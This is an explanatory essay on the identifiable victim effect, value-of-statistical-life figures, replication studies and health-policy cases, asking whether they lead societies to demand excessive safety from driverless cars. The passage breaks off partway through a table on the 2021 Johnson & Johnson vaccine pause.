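# The identifiable victim effect and the risk societies accept from autonomous AI

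## What are identified victims, statistical lives and acceptable-risk thresholds?

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help, or more weight, to a particular person in danger than to the deaths expected from small risks that a policy spreads across a population. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, link it to societies' familiar habit of reacting to harm and spending on treatment ahead of prevention. The effect may also matter for machines that act without a human operator. When a driverless car kills someone, the victim has a name and a family. If the car drives better than a human, other people are alive because of it, but nobody knows who they are, including the people themselves. A public that responds only to identified victims might hold the machine to a standard so strict that more people die than under a looser one. Driverless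 cars are the natural place to test this worry because human and machine drivers can both be measured by deaths per mile.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the contrast between identified victims and statistical lives in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), which considers what it is worth to prevent deaths through public spending. In his first case, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with coins. In the second, people learn that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate, with "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths". Schelling wrote that few people would shed a tear or write a check in the second case.

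The girl's operation would extend her life by only some months, while the hospital deaths could take decades from many people, so the tax could save more years of life. But the two cases differ in several ways. The girl has an age and a hair color, her need is certain and close, and the appeal is for a gift, whereas the hospitals need a tax. The passage makes it plausible that people respond to a particular person as such, but it can't show that this is the cause. Psychologists later ran experiments to separate the possible causes.

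Schelling explained the effect in terms of emotion. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, quote him as saying that a particular death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical.

An identified victim is a particular person whom observers know has suffered harm or is about to suffer it. The public need not know the person's name. Small and Loewenstein used a very weak form of identification, telling some donors that a charity had already chosen a family to house but not which family. A statistical life is one expected death that a policy or product causes or prevents across a population, where nobody can say whose death it is. If a thousand people each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying, one statistical life is at stake.

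Identified victims and statistical lives differ partly in timing. Economists call a judgment ex ante when it rests on each person's chances beforehand, and ex post when it rests on who in fact came to harm. The same road death can be statistical in January, when the safety budget is under discussion, and identified in June, after the crash. Statistical lives belong to real people, and some critics have pressed this point hard, as Linnerooth did with the accusation of murder in her title, *Murdering Statistical Lives*.

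### The value of a statistical life

Governments need a way to compare money with deaths that have not happened yet. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, or will accept for a small increase, divided by the size of the change in risk. In an example from the economist Kip Viscusi, reported by Marketplace (2019), 10,000 workers each take $1,000 in extra pay for a job with a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The group can expect one death and receives $10 million in total (10,000 × $1,000), so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure adds up payments for small risks, so it does not mean that any worker agreed to die for $10 million.

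Policy analysts value a small reduction in risk across a population by counting the deaths it is expected to prevent. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, imagines a city of one million people where cleaner air lowers everyone's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000, which saves two expected lives. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025. At that value, the cleaner air is worth $28.4 million to the city, or $28.40 per resident, and a measure that provides it for less passes the cost-benefit test. The figure began at $9.1 million for 2012, in the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), and has risen with prices and incomes.

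The history of the concept bears on identified victims. Around 1950 the RAND Corporation, a think tank that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, used early computers to design a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. According to Banzhaf, the model compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and gave the lives of the aircrews a weight of zero. The resulting plan was to fill the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, including many decoys. It infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of whom were former pilots.

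RAND's economists then spent a decade studying how to weigh lives against dollars. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under Schelling, tried to infer the dollar value of a pilot's life from Air Force decisions. The Air Force's spending on an ejection capsule for one bomber implied a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9.0 million. Carlson thought this estimate, one of the first of its kind, was high partly because generals who had once flown identified with the men at risk.

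In Banzhaf's account, Schelling asked what a lower probability of death is worth, and to whom, instead of what a human life is worth. He changed whose valuation counted by answering the second part with "the people who may die". Each of them values a small reduction in their own risk before anyone knows who the victims will be, so an agency that uses the resulting number excludes identified victims from its calculation from the start.

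*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a paper on automated driving, warns against applying the value of a statistical life where death is fairly certain, because it concerns anticipated deaths and not actual ones. Suppose a country spends $30 million to rescue one trapped miner, while its road agency spends no more than $14.2 million to prevent each expected death. These figures alone do not show that the country is inconsistent. Someone who calls the rescue a mistake must also argue that a life about to end for certain should count no more than many small risks that add up to one expected death.

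The term "value of a statistical life" has also caused trouble. Banzhaf recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned a lower value to elderly people's lives in 2003, because they had fewer years left, and retreated after a public outcry over the "senior death discount". The economist Trudy Cameron has proposed dropping the term and speaking of people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks". She has a point, because most listeners notice the word "life" and overlook "statistical".

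### The human baseline and the threshold

People usually judge whether a machine is safe enough by comparing it with the human baseline, the rate of harm when people perform the same task under the same conditions. For American roads, the official count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 and 1.19 for 2024. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12, about 10% higher. Human driving therefore results in roughly ten to twelve deaths per billion miles, depending on the period and the source.

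The choice of which human drivers to compare with makes a much larger difference. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* points out that the national rate, 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, which is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and less than half the national rate. The right baseline depends on which trips robotaxis replace. The national rate is appropriate if they replace all driving, including drunk driving, but the lower rate is fairer if they mostly carry people who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

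A robotaxi that works in a few cities does not face the conditions of the average American road, so Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compares its cars with human drivers on the same roads. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Slotkin, reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes than human drivers in which someone was seriously injured or killed. The figures are Waymo's own, but Slotkin notes that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

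An acceptable-risk threshold is the highest rate of harm at which a system may be used. An authority can set it as an absolute rate, such as three deaths per billion miles or, at the extreme, zero deaths. It can also set the threshold relative to the harm people cause when doing the same task. The least strict rule of this kind, a positive risk balance, requires only that the system cause less total harm than people do; a stricter rule might allow only half as much harm, or a tenth. The authority can also leave out the number and require that the system pose "no unreasonable risk", which leaves the decision to whoever judges what is reasonable. Regulators' choices vary by country and technology.

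These forms behave differently over time. When human drivers improve, an absolute rate stays the same, while a threshold based on comparison with them becomes stricter. A fleet with eleven deaths per billion miles would have been safer than the American average in 2022 but less safe than NHTSA's figure for early 2026. A standard of reasonableness can become stricter or looser overnight, and it seems the most likely to be influenced by a recent victim, because somebody has to apply it after the crash, when the victim is known.

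### One billion miles

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A driverless fleet covers 1 billion miles a year on roads where human drivers would cause 12 deaths, roughly the American rate of 2024. The fleet cuts deaths by 80%:

- deaths with the fleet: 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 a year
- lives saved: 12 − 2.4 = 9.6 a year

The 2.4 people the fleet kills are identified victims. Reporters can name them, their families can sue, and a legislator can show their pictures at a hearing. The 9.6 people it saves are statistical lives, because no investigation will be able to identify them. If a regulator allows no deaths, the fleet stays off the road, people drive the billion miles themselves, and those 9.6 people die. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the loss is about $136 million a year.

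This fleet would meet a limit of three deaths per billion miles. It would also have a positive risk balance, even compared with Koopman's sober drivers, though the improvement would shrink from 80% to about 50%. It would rarely meet the zero rule. The fleet averages 2.4 deaths a year, so if deaths are independent, it has only about a 9% chance of getting through a given year without one. Even if it were ten times safer, it would break the rule in roughly one year in five.

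The usual account omits that the 12 people killed by human drivers also have names, and families who grieve just as much. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco during which stalled Waymo cars made the local news although they had hurt nobody. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths went unremarked. Names alone therefore cannot explain the difference in reaction. When a robotaxi kills someone, his widow can say what killed him. But nobody can identify which of the 12 the fleet would have spared, so a widow whose husband died because robotaxis were banned cannot say that the ban killed him.

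The 2.4 people who die with driverless cars need not be among the 12 who would have died with human drivers. A driverless car may make mistakes that a person would not, and kill someone who would have been safe with a human at the wheel. The 9.6 is a net figure, so the change may save more people than that while putting some others in danger.

### The argument as a chain

The claim under test has four links: people overweight identified victims, this raises the safety they demand of AI, regulators follow that demand, and more people die as a result. The conclusion needs all four links, and any of them could fail. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold should give the whole claim only about a 41% chance.

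The evidence is mixed even for the psychological claim, which looks like the safest. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports three experiments in which subjects allocated vaccines. In two of them, identifying a single recipient had no effect or a negative one. The word "overweight" also carries a moral judgment, since people might be right to give identified victims extra weight.

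Even if the identifiable victim effect is real, people could demand very safe machines for some other reason. Slotkin is convinced that the double standard exists and leads to deaths, but he explains it without identified victims. In his account, nearly every driver thinks they are better than average, so people compare the car to an idealized version of themselves. They also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, and with a machine there is often nobody to blame or forgive. If these reasons fully explain the double standard, people would demand just as much safety even if they never learned a victim's name.

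Regulators may not give identified victims extra weight. A transport department that values every expected death at $14.2 million has a procedure that ignores who the victims are, and its staff can follow it even when newspapers focus on named victims. Laboratory studies of donors will not show whether staff would do so after a notorious crash, because that depends on how institutions behave.

Finally, a strict threshold might not lead to more deaths overall. The illustration assumes that the alternative to the fleet is human driving as it is now, but cities have other options. Slotkin himself reports that Helsinki, which lowered its speed limits over decades, had no road deaths in the year to July 2025. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues that the choice between robotaxi deaths and lives saved is a false one, and it attributes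 Waymo's lead over its rivals to a slow and deliberate rollout. If caution helped make the cars safe, then some of the delay that appears harmful in the billion-mile calculation was necessary to reach 80%.

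## Do people care more about an identified victim?

The belief that people care more about an identified victim rests largely on psychology experiments published between 1997 and 2007, most with fewer than 250 participants. Larger studies since then have mostly found a much weaker effect, or none. The results are hard to compare because researchers have used the same name for several effects.

### Four differences between the girl and the hospitals

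People who read about Schelling's six-year-old know that a particular child is in danger. They also know a few details about her, they are thinking of one child instead of many, and she is the whole group that needs saving. Any of these could explain why they send money.

A victim can be identified without any personal details. Vivid details, such as a name, a face or a story, are a separate factor and give people something to imagine. The singularity effect is the tendency to respond more to one victim than to a group, and it can arise even when people are shown the name and face of everyone in the group. The share of a group at risk is also a separate factor. If 120 people die in a plane crash, they are a tiny fraction of the millions who fly that year, but once the plane has crashed they are seen as all 120 of the people on board.

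The plane example comes from *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), the first attempt to test the possible causes separately. The causes tested included certainty, since an identified victim will usually die unless someone acts, and timing, since people judge such cases after the event, when it is easier to blame somebody. The paper did not test singularity. Subjects read descriptions of risks and accidents with and without each feature, then rated how important it was to save the victims or reduce the risk. Only one feature, the share of the group at risk, had a strong effect.

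On this account, identified victims and statistical lives differ only by degree, according to the share of a group that will die. At one end of the scale everyone in the group will die, and at the other a small risk is spread over a whole population. Anyone who describes a death can change that share by choosing a different group. The 2.4 deaths in the billion-mile example are a tiny share of the people who ride in the fleet or cross the road in front of it, but a pedestrian who dies at a crossing can be described as a group of one, in which the share is 100%.

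### The experiments behind the effect

Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share at risk fully explained the effect, so they tested identification with no personal detail. In their laboratory study, 76 students received $10 each in tokens, and half of them then lost the money by drawing a card. Each of the others could share their $10 with one of the students who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it just afterwards gave $2.12.

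In their field study, 234 people in Pittsburgh could donate some of the $5 they had just earned to help house a poor family. They gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not. This is the cleanest evidence that identification matters by itself, but it is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was about 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how much donations vary from person to person), compared with roughly 0.6 in the laboratory.

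In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied the number of victims and the personal details given about them. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. The money would save all of the children or none, so the share at risk was the same in both cases. Some students learned nothing more, while others received the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages, names and a picture.

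The average pledge for a single child was 47.17 with no details and 83.90 with the child's age, name and picture. For eight children, the averages were 44.11 and 43.48, so identifying the group made almost no difference. The increase for a single child was statistically significant only when there was a picture. Each condition had about 30 students and their pledges varied enormously, so these averages are unstable. For example, giving only the child's age produced an average of 26.45, lower than giving no details, probably by chance. But Kogut and Ritov found the main pattern again in a later study with real contributions.

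Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, asked what happens when people know about the effect before they give. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey and then handed them an appeal from Save the Children. Some saw a picture and a short description of a little girl, and the others read facts about hunger in Africa. Half of each group first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Average donations were:

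| Appeal | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Identified girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved giving to the girl and barely changed giving to the statistical victims. Without the lesson, people gave the girl 2.4 times as much as they gave the statistical victims. With it, they gave her only 8% more. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation weakens sympathy for an identified victim but does not create sympathy for statistical ones. That is bad for a charity, which wants total giving to rise, but it might be better for a regulator, because a safety threshold depends on how much identified victims count relative to statistical ones.

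The lesson may have worked partly by implying that people give the girl too much. To test this, Small and colleagues ran a second study with 99 participants, some of whom read instead that people give too little to statistical victims. *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, a summary of the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, reports that the girl received $1.37 with this wording and $1.00 with the original, while statistical victims received $1.43 and $1.12. She had no advantage with either wording. In another study, people gave $2.38 when the appeal showed only the identified child, but $1.43 when it also included statistics. If news audiences react like these donors, a story about a robotaxi's victim might provoke a weaker response when it also gives the fleet's safety record.

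None of these comparisons shows which feature of the girl mattered. She differed from the statistics in all four ways at once.

Most researchers explain the effect by emotion. In *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Genevsky, Vastfjall and colleagues found that people gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to orphans shown as silhouettes. Kogut and Ritov's participants reported the most distress over a single identified child. But in the first study by Small and colleagues, people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The feelings of those who read about the girl did correlate more strongly with their donations, at .55 compared with .33 to .39 in the other three conditions. Perhaps identifying a victim makes people act on the sympathy they already have, without increasing it much.

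### Does concern fade as the numbers grow?

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll have argued that compassion is strongest for a single victim and fades as the number of victims grows. A related idea, psychophysical numbing, is about the proportion of lives saved. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe the classic 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats this preference as an error, because knowing about people who can't be helped is no reason to do less for those who can.

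The evidence that compassion fades as the number of victims grows is now weak. In a signed peer review of another team's manuscript, the psychologist Gilad Feldman collected recent studies, several of which found the opposite. In a 2022 study, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one. In a 2023 study, three adults received more help than one. A third study found that people donated a larger share of their money when more children needed help.

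The weaker claim that concern grows too slowly with numbers is easier to defend. Kogut and Ritov's students pledged about as much for eight unidentified children as for one, or roughly an eighth as much per child. Such insensitivity to numbers could distort safety rules even without an identifiable victim effect. Someone whose reaction to deaths or to lives saved barely depends on how many there are will see little difference between a fleet that kills 2.4 people and human drivers who kill 12, whether or not the victims are named.

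### What the larger studies found

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments. According to Feldman, it found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That equals a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would have been about 23 cents in Small and Loewenstein's field study.

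Within that average, the effect differed between single victims and groups, which fits Kogut and Ritov's results. Experiments that identified a single victim averaged r = .10, while those that identified a group averaged r = −.09, which was not clearly different from zero. But the three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants that found r = .004.

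Small studies found large effects and big ones found tiny effects, as we would expect if small studies were published mostly when they found an effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalyzed the same experiments with a method that corrects for this publication bias. They estimated an effect of r = .002, or about one cent in the field study. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

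They also repeated the experiment with the girl and the statistics, but did not reproduce the original result. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and at most 0.3% allowing for statistical error. In the original experiment, it explained about 6%.

Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate in the one attempt listed in FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* entry, by Majumder and colleagues (2024). They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after checks. People were no more willing to give to a single identified child than to a single unidentified one, and they reported no more distress or sympathy. Participants did offer less to children whom the appeal described as Russian, so learning who a victim is can evidently reduce concern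 as well as increase it.

*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) used real money. It was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. Across two studies, 3,671 people each chose between keeping 60 pence while a poor child received 10, and keeping 50 pence while the child also received 50. When the experimenters had already picked the child, 93% made the generous choice, compared with 92% when they had not. In the second study, 91% were generous when they were given the child's name, age and photograph, compared with 93% when they were given none of these.

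Feldman lists three more studies from 2021, with 1,508 people in total, in which Västfjäll and a colleague found no overall effect of identification. More recently, UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reported on a review in which the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report.

Feldman co-wrote several of the failed replications and is open about his stake in the matter. He says he came to the subject "hoping to find a solid phenomenon". Vu's team and Västfjäll's team reached similar results without him, so the case against the effect does not depend on one laboratory.

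### How far can the effect be defended?

Majumder's participants could offer at most $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov's original students could name any sum. The offers averaged about $3 and many people offered the full $5, which left less room for a difference to show. The money was also imaginary, which may have made people more generous. This is a weaker objection, because most of Kogut and Ritov's students had made hypothetical pledges too, including those in the study that Majumder's team repeated.

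Vu and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own data. When over 90% of people are already generous to an unidentified child, identifying the child can hardly raise that share. However, some participants saw only their own payment and had to click a button to learn what the child would get. Many didn't click, and the share who made the generous choice fell to around 60%, which left plenty of room for identification to help. Even so, in the second study 64% of people made the generous choice for an identified child and 66% for an unidentified one. In the first study, somewhat more people were generous when the experimenters had already picked the child, but the difference was not statistically significant.

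Vu's team had a large enough sample to reliably detect an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. They had a good chance of finding an effect of 0.55, the average they calculated for the older experiments, but could easily have missed one of 0.10, the meta-analysis's uncorrected figure.

Online samples may also behave differently from people who meet an experimenter face to face. Small and her colleagues approached people in public places, handed them cash and waited for them to return an envelope. If the effect occurs only in such settings, it may come more from social pressure than from concern for the victim. It would then be less relevant to robotaxis, because most people learn of a crash on a screen, with nobody waiting for their reaction.

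The changes in materials seem less important. Majumder's team slightly distorted the original photographs and replaced the Israeli names with American ones. If changes like these can make the effect disappear, it is too fragile to explain how whole societies regulate technology.

The statistical correction can also be challenged. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a Replication Index blog post about the type of method that Maier and colleagues used, explains how such a method can shrink a real effect. The method averages over many models and by default gives half of the initial weight to those in which the effect is exactly zero. In the post's example, a true effect of .20 first shrinks to .10, because the other models also favor small effects, and then to .05 when the method averages it with zero. An average near zero can also result from positive and negative effects that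 cancel out.

This is a good reason not to rely on the figure of .002. Even without correction, though, the figure was only .05, and the largest studies found almost no effect. Identifying a victim probably does little by itself, on average, to increase help. A single child shown in a photograph may still attract somewhat more help, perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation (r = .10), though publication bias may have inflated that figure.

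Some identified victims do draw a national response. In 1987 an 18-month-old girl, Jessica McClure ("Baby Jessica"), spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and Jenni and Loewenstein report that her family received over $700,000 in donations. The failed replications do not contradict such cases. Experimenters show each participant one appeal and measure the average response, whereas the whole country followed McClure's story for more than two days. Having a name and a face is not enough to attract donations, since most children in danger have both and receive nothing from strangers.

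The experiments therefore measure how much weight people give to a victim they are shown. They provide little evidence on which victims the public hears about. If the first deaths that a new technology causes get far more coverage than ordinary road deaths, the public could react strongly to them because of that coverage and the technology's novelty, even though identification adds almost nothing in an average experiment.

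### From donations to tolerated risk

Nearly all of these experiments measure donations. A donor gives up a little money to help someone in need, while a voter or regulator who sets a safety threshold decides what risks other people must face. Unlike an unusually generous donation, an unusually strict threshold can make other people worse off.

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, distinguishes a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people favor a project with an identified victim over one that does equal good for the money. In the strong form, they favor it even though the other project would do more good. The argument about AI depends on the strong form, because the claim is that people will accept more deaths overall to avoid identified ones.

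For the public to reject the fleet in the billion-mile example, the effect would have to make each identified death count for more than five statistical ones (12 ÷ 2.4). This assumes that the public sees only the machine's victims as identified.

In the original experiment, people gave 2.4 times as much to the girl as to the statistical victims. If that ratio applied to deaths, people would accept this fleet but refuse one that killed more than about five people a year. An effect of the size the meta-analysis found (r = .05) would have raised donations by about 10% in Small and Loewenstein's field study. With 10% extra weight, people would refuse only fleets that killed more than about 11 people a year. Donations are a poor measure of how people weigh deaths, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that the effect alone could not produce a demand for zero deaths, even if it were as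 large as the early experiments found.

A few studies come closer to measuring which risks people tolerate. Jenni and Loewenstein asked about government priorities and found that these depended on the share of people at risk. They also cite a 1990 experiment in which people tolerated a vaccine's risks less when its side effects threatened a smaller group, even though nobody could tell in advance who belonged to it. Like a driverless car, a vaccine protects most people and harms a few, so the experiment suggests that the public would be less tolerant of a car that mainly endangered one kind of person, such as wheelchair users, than of one that spread the same number of deaths over everybody.

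Doctors may be affected as well. Kogut and Ritov describe a study, also from 1990, in which physicians were more likely to order an extra test when considering an individual patient than when considering a group of such patients. But Feldman lists a 2021 study that found no strong support for the effect on whether people follow public health advice, and the vaccine-allocation experiments mentioned earlier gave mixed results. There is too little of this research to settle the matter.

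People might also react more strongly to an identified wrongdoer. Small and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which people were angrier at an identified offender than at an unidentified one and punished him more. A robotaxi company is the same identified defendant after each of its crashes, whereas the deaths that human drivers cause have thousands of different culprits. This could explain a harsher reaction to robotaxis even though the victims of human drivers have names too. But the study dates from the same period as the experiments that later failed, and Feldman advises similar caution about it.

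This makes the first link in the argument much weaker than it looked. Someone who gave each of the four links an 80% chance of being true would give the whole argument about a 41% chance. Lowering the first link to 30% reduces that to about 15%. The 15% applies only to the identified-victim explanation, and people may have other reasons for demanding very safe machines.

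## Has public policy favoured identified victims?

Experiments on giving don't show how governments behave. Health services and drug regulators have chosen between identified patients and statistical lives for decades, so their record is the natural place to look for the effect in policy that predates AI. But in nearly every case, something other than identification could explain their decisions.

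### The rule of rescue and Oregon's list

In health policy, the urge to save the person in front of us is called the rule of rescue, a term coined by the bioethicist Albert Jonsen. In *Bentham in a box*, Jonsen (1986) compared modern health planners to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham because both try to calculate which course of action does the most good. He expected the urge to rescue the dying to survive any such calculation.

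McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, distinguish several parts of the urge to rescue. People prefer identifiable lives to statistical ones, they react with horror to an avoidable death, and they put saving lives ahead of other medical benefits. Only the preference for identifiable lives is the identifiable victim effect. Someone could have the other reactions about a patient who has not fallen ill yet.

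The standard example is Oregon, which in 1987 stopped paying for most transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died that December while his family was still raising money for a bone marrow transplant. The case drew national attention, but legislators declined to restore the funding. John Kitzhaber, a doctor who led the state senate, pointed out that many poor Oregonians lacked basic care, and the state set out to cover more people for fewer treatments.

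Around 1990, a state commission ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness to choose among them. Its first list put capping a tooth above removing an inflamed appendix. Suppose a cap costs $40 and an appendectomy costs $6,000. The state can cap 150 teeth for the price of one appendectomy, so caps rank higher if 150 of them add slightly more well-being in total than saving one life. The commission then reordered the list by category, putting treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third.

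The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that the first list conflicted with the rule of rescue, since people can't stand by while an identified person is visibly in danger. But the list contained only conditions, so someone who will get appendicitis next year is just as statistical as someone who will need a tooth capped. The commissioners refused to let many small benefits outweigh a life, which didn't require knowing whose life it was. When Oregon had to decide about an identified child, it turned him down. The outcry over his death may have made the state keener on life-saving care afterwards, but on its face the episode is a poor example of a government favoring identified victims.

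### NICE and the patients nobody knows

Britain has debated the question more explicitly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and usually rejects treatments that cost too much per QALY.

NICE asked its Citizens Council, a panel of 27 members of the public, whether it should follow the rule of rescue. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) reports that six members opposed any exceptions, arguing that the NHS has no duty to save life at any cost. The other 21 wanted exceptions in certain cases and listed what NICE should consider, such as whether the treatment would prevent an immediate death, whether the patient had a good chance of living longer, what it would cost everyone else, and whether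 a refusal would make people think less of their society. None of their 11 criteria concerns whether the patient's identity is known, so the panel was defending urgent care more than identified patients.

NICE overruled the panel in 2008. According to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*, the news came a week after NICE had turned down four kidney cancer drugs that extended life by five or six months. NICE reasoned that spending too much on one patient may deny care to others. Its clinical director added that a formal rule was unnecessary because existing guidance already let NICE exceed its normal limit in exceptional cases. In *Our principles*, NICE still says it "cannot apply" the rule because it must also consider people "who are not known and not represented", which is a clear commitment to statistical lives.

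NICE's spending on very rare diseases is harder to reconcile with this commitment. When its normal limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, a separate program for these diseases allowed £100,000, and up to £300,000 if a drug's benefits were especially large. NICE recommended all of the first 13 drugs it considered under the program. Researchers have estimated that the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for between £5,000 and £15,000. On those figures, other patients lost between about 7 and 60 QALYs for each one bought at the higher limits.

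These patients are unusually easy to identify. Some of the diseases affect fewer than ten new people a year, and patients and carers describe their lives to the committee. But the diseases are severe, good evidence is hard to collect from so few people, and companies may not develop such drugs unless they can charge a lot. NICE cites all three reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the extra money, if any, is due to identification.

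Funding a drug also differs from rescuing one person. A NICE recommendation covers everyone who will develop the disease in future, and nobody knows who most of them are. Cookson and colleagues (2008), in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, doubt that national policy should exempt a whole group of unidentified people from the usual limits, even if there is a case for exempting identified individuals.

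### The price of a year of life

Critics of regulation often point to how unevenly the United States spends money on saving lives. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

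This spread doesn't show a bias toward identified victims. Doctors know who their patients are, but nobody can say whose cancer a limit on benzene will prevent, so if governments favored identified victims, we might expect the most expensive measures to be medical. But the median toxin control costs almost 150 times as much as the median medical measure. Dread of chemicals, or anger at the companies that release them, would explain that better. The medians are also weak evidence against the bias, because the medical category includes vaccinations and advice to quit smoking, and because a measure's low cost doesn't show the most a government would have paid for it.

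The estimates also include measures that were never adopted, so they can't be treated as a record of what governments chose to do. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls and that no agency had ever implemented any of the nine. The most expensive, controlling chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life, was never even proposed. Agencies had often rejected such measures because the costs exceeded the benefits.

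In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham calculated that the same money could save another 60,200 lives a year if the country spent it better. Graham called the shortfall "statistical murder". But Heinzerling found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in that study had never been implemented, so much of the money could not be redirected because it was not being spent. Tengs replied that, according to experts, companies had adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Companies seem unlikely to volunteer for controls this expensive. Heinzerling was not neutral, having testified to the Senate about Graham's nomination to oversee federal regulation, but anyone can check the public record to see whether an agency issued a rule.

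### Laws that carry a victim's name

Legislation looks like better evidence, since legislators pass some laws openly in response to one person's death. Congress passed Megan's Law in 1996 after a neighbor murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. The law required states to release information about convicted sex offenders, and without her murder it might have passed years later or not at all.

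Even so, other features of her case could help explain the law. It involved a crime that parents dread and a culprit everyone could blame, and her parents campaigned for the law. Her death also exposed a specific gap, because the family had not known that the man across the street had previous convictions. We also don't see the many named children whose deaths led to no law. A fair test would compare two problems that kill equally many people, with similar dread, blame, lobbying and evidence, where the victims are known in only one of them. Psychologists have run roughly this experiment on donations, but there seems to be no equivalent for budgets or laws. All the cases in this section fall well short of that standard, though the NICE case perhaps comes closest because a single agency applied different limits and published its reasons.

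### Six blood clots and a ten-day pause

The closest parallel to suspending a robotaxi fleet after a crash is probably the 2021 recommendation to pause Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended the pause on April 13, after six of about 6.8 million recipients had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot (Advisory Board, 2021). The agencies said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution".

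Ten days later the CDC's advisory committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, set out the evidence. By April 21, doctors had confirmed 15 cases of clots combined with low platelets among 7.98 million doses. Three of the patients had died. All 15 were women, and 13 of them were under 50. The CDC's models gave these estimates for every million doses, compared with not vaccinating:

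| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | Covid deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
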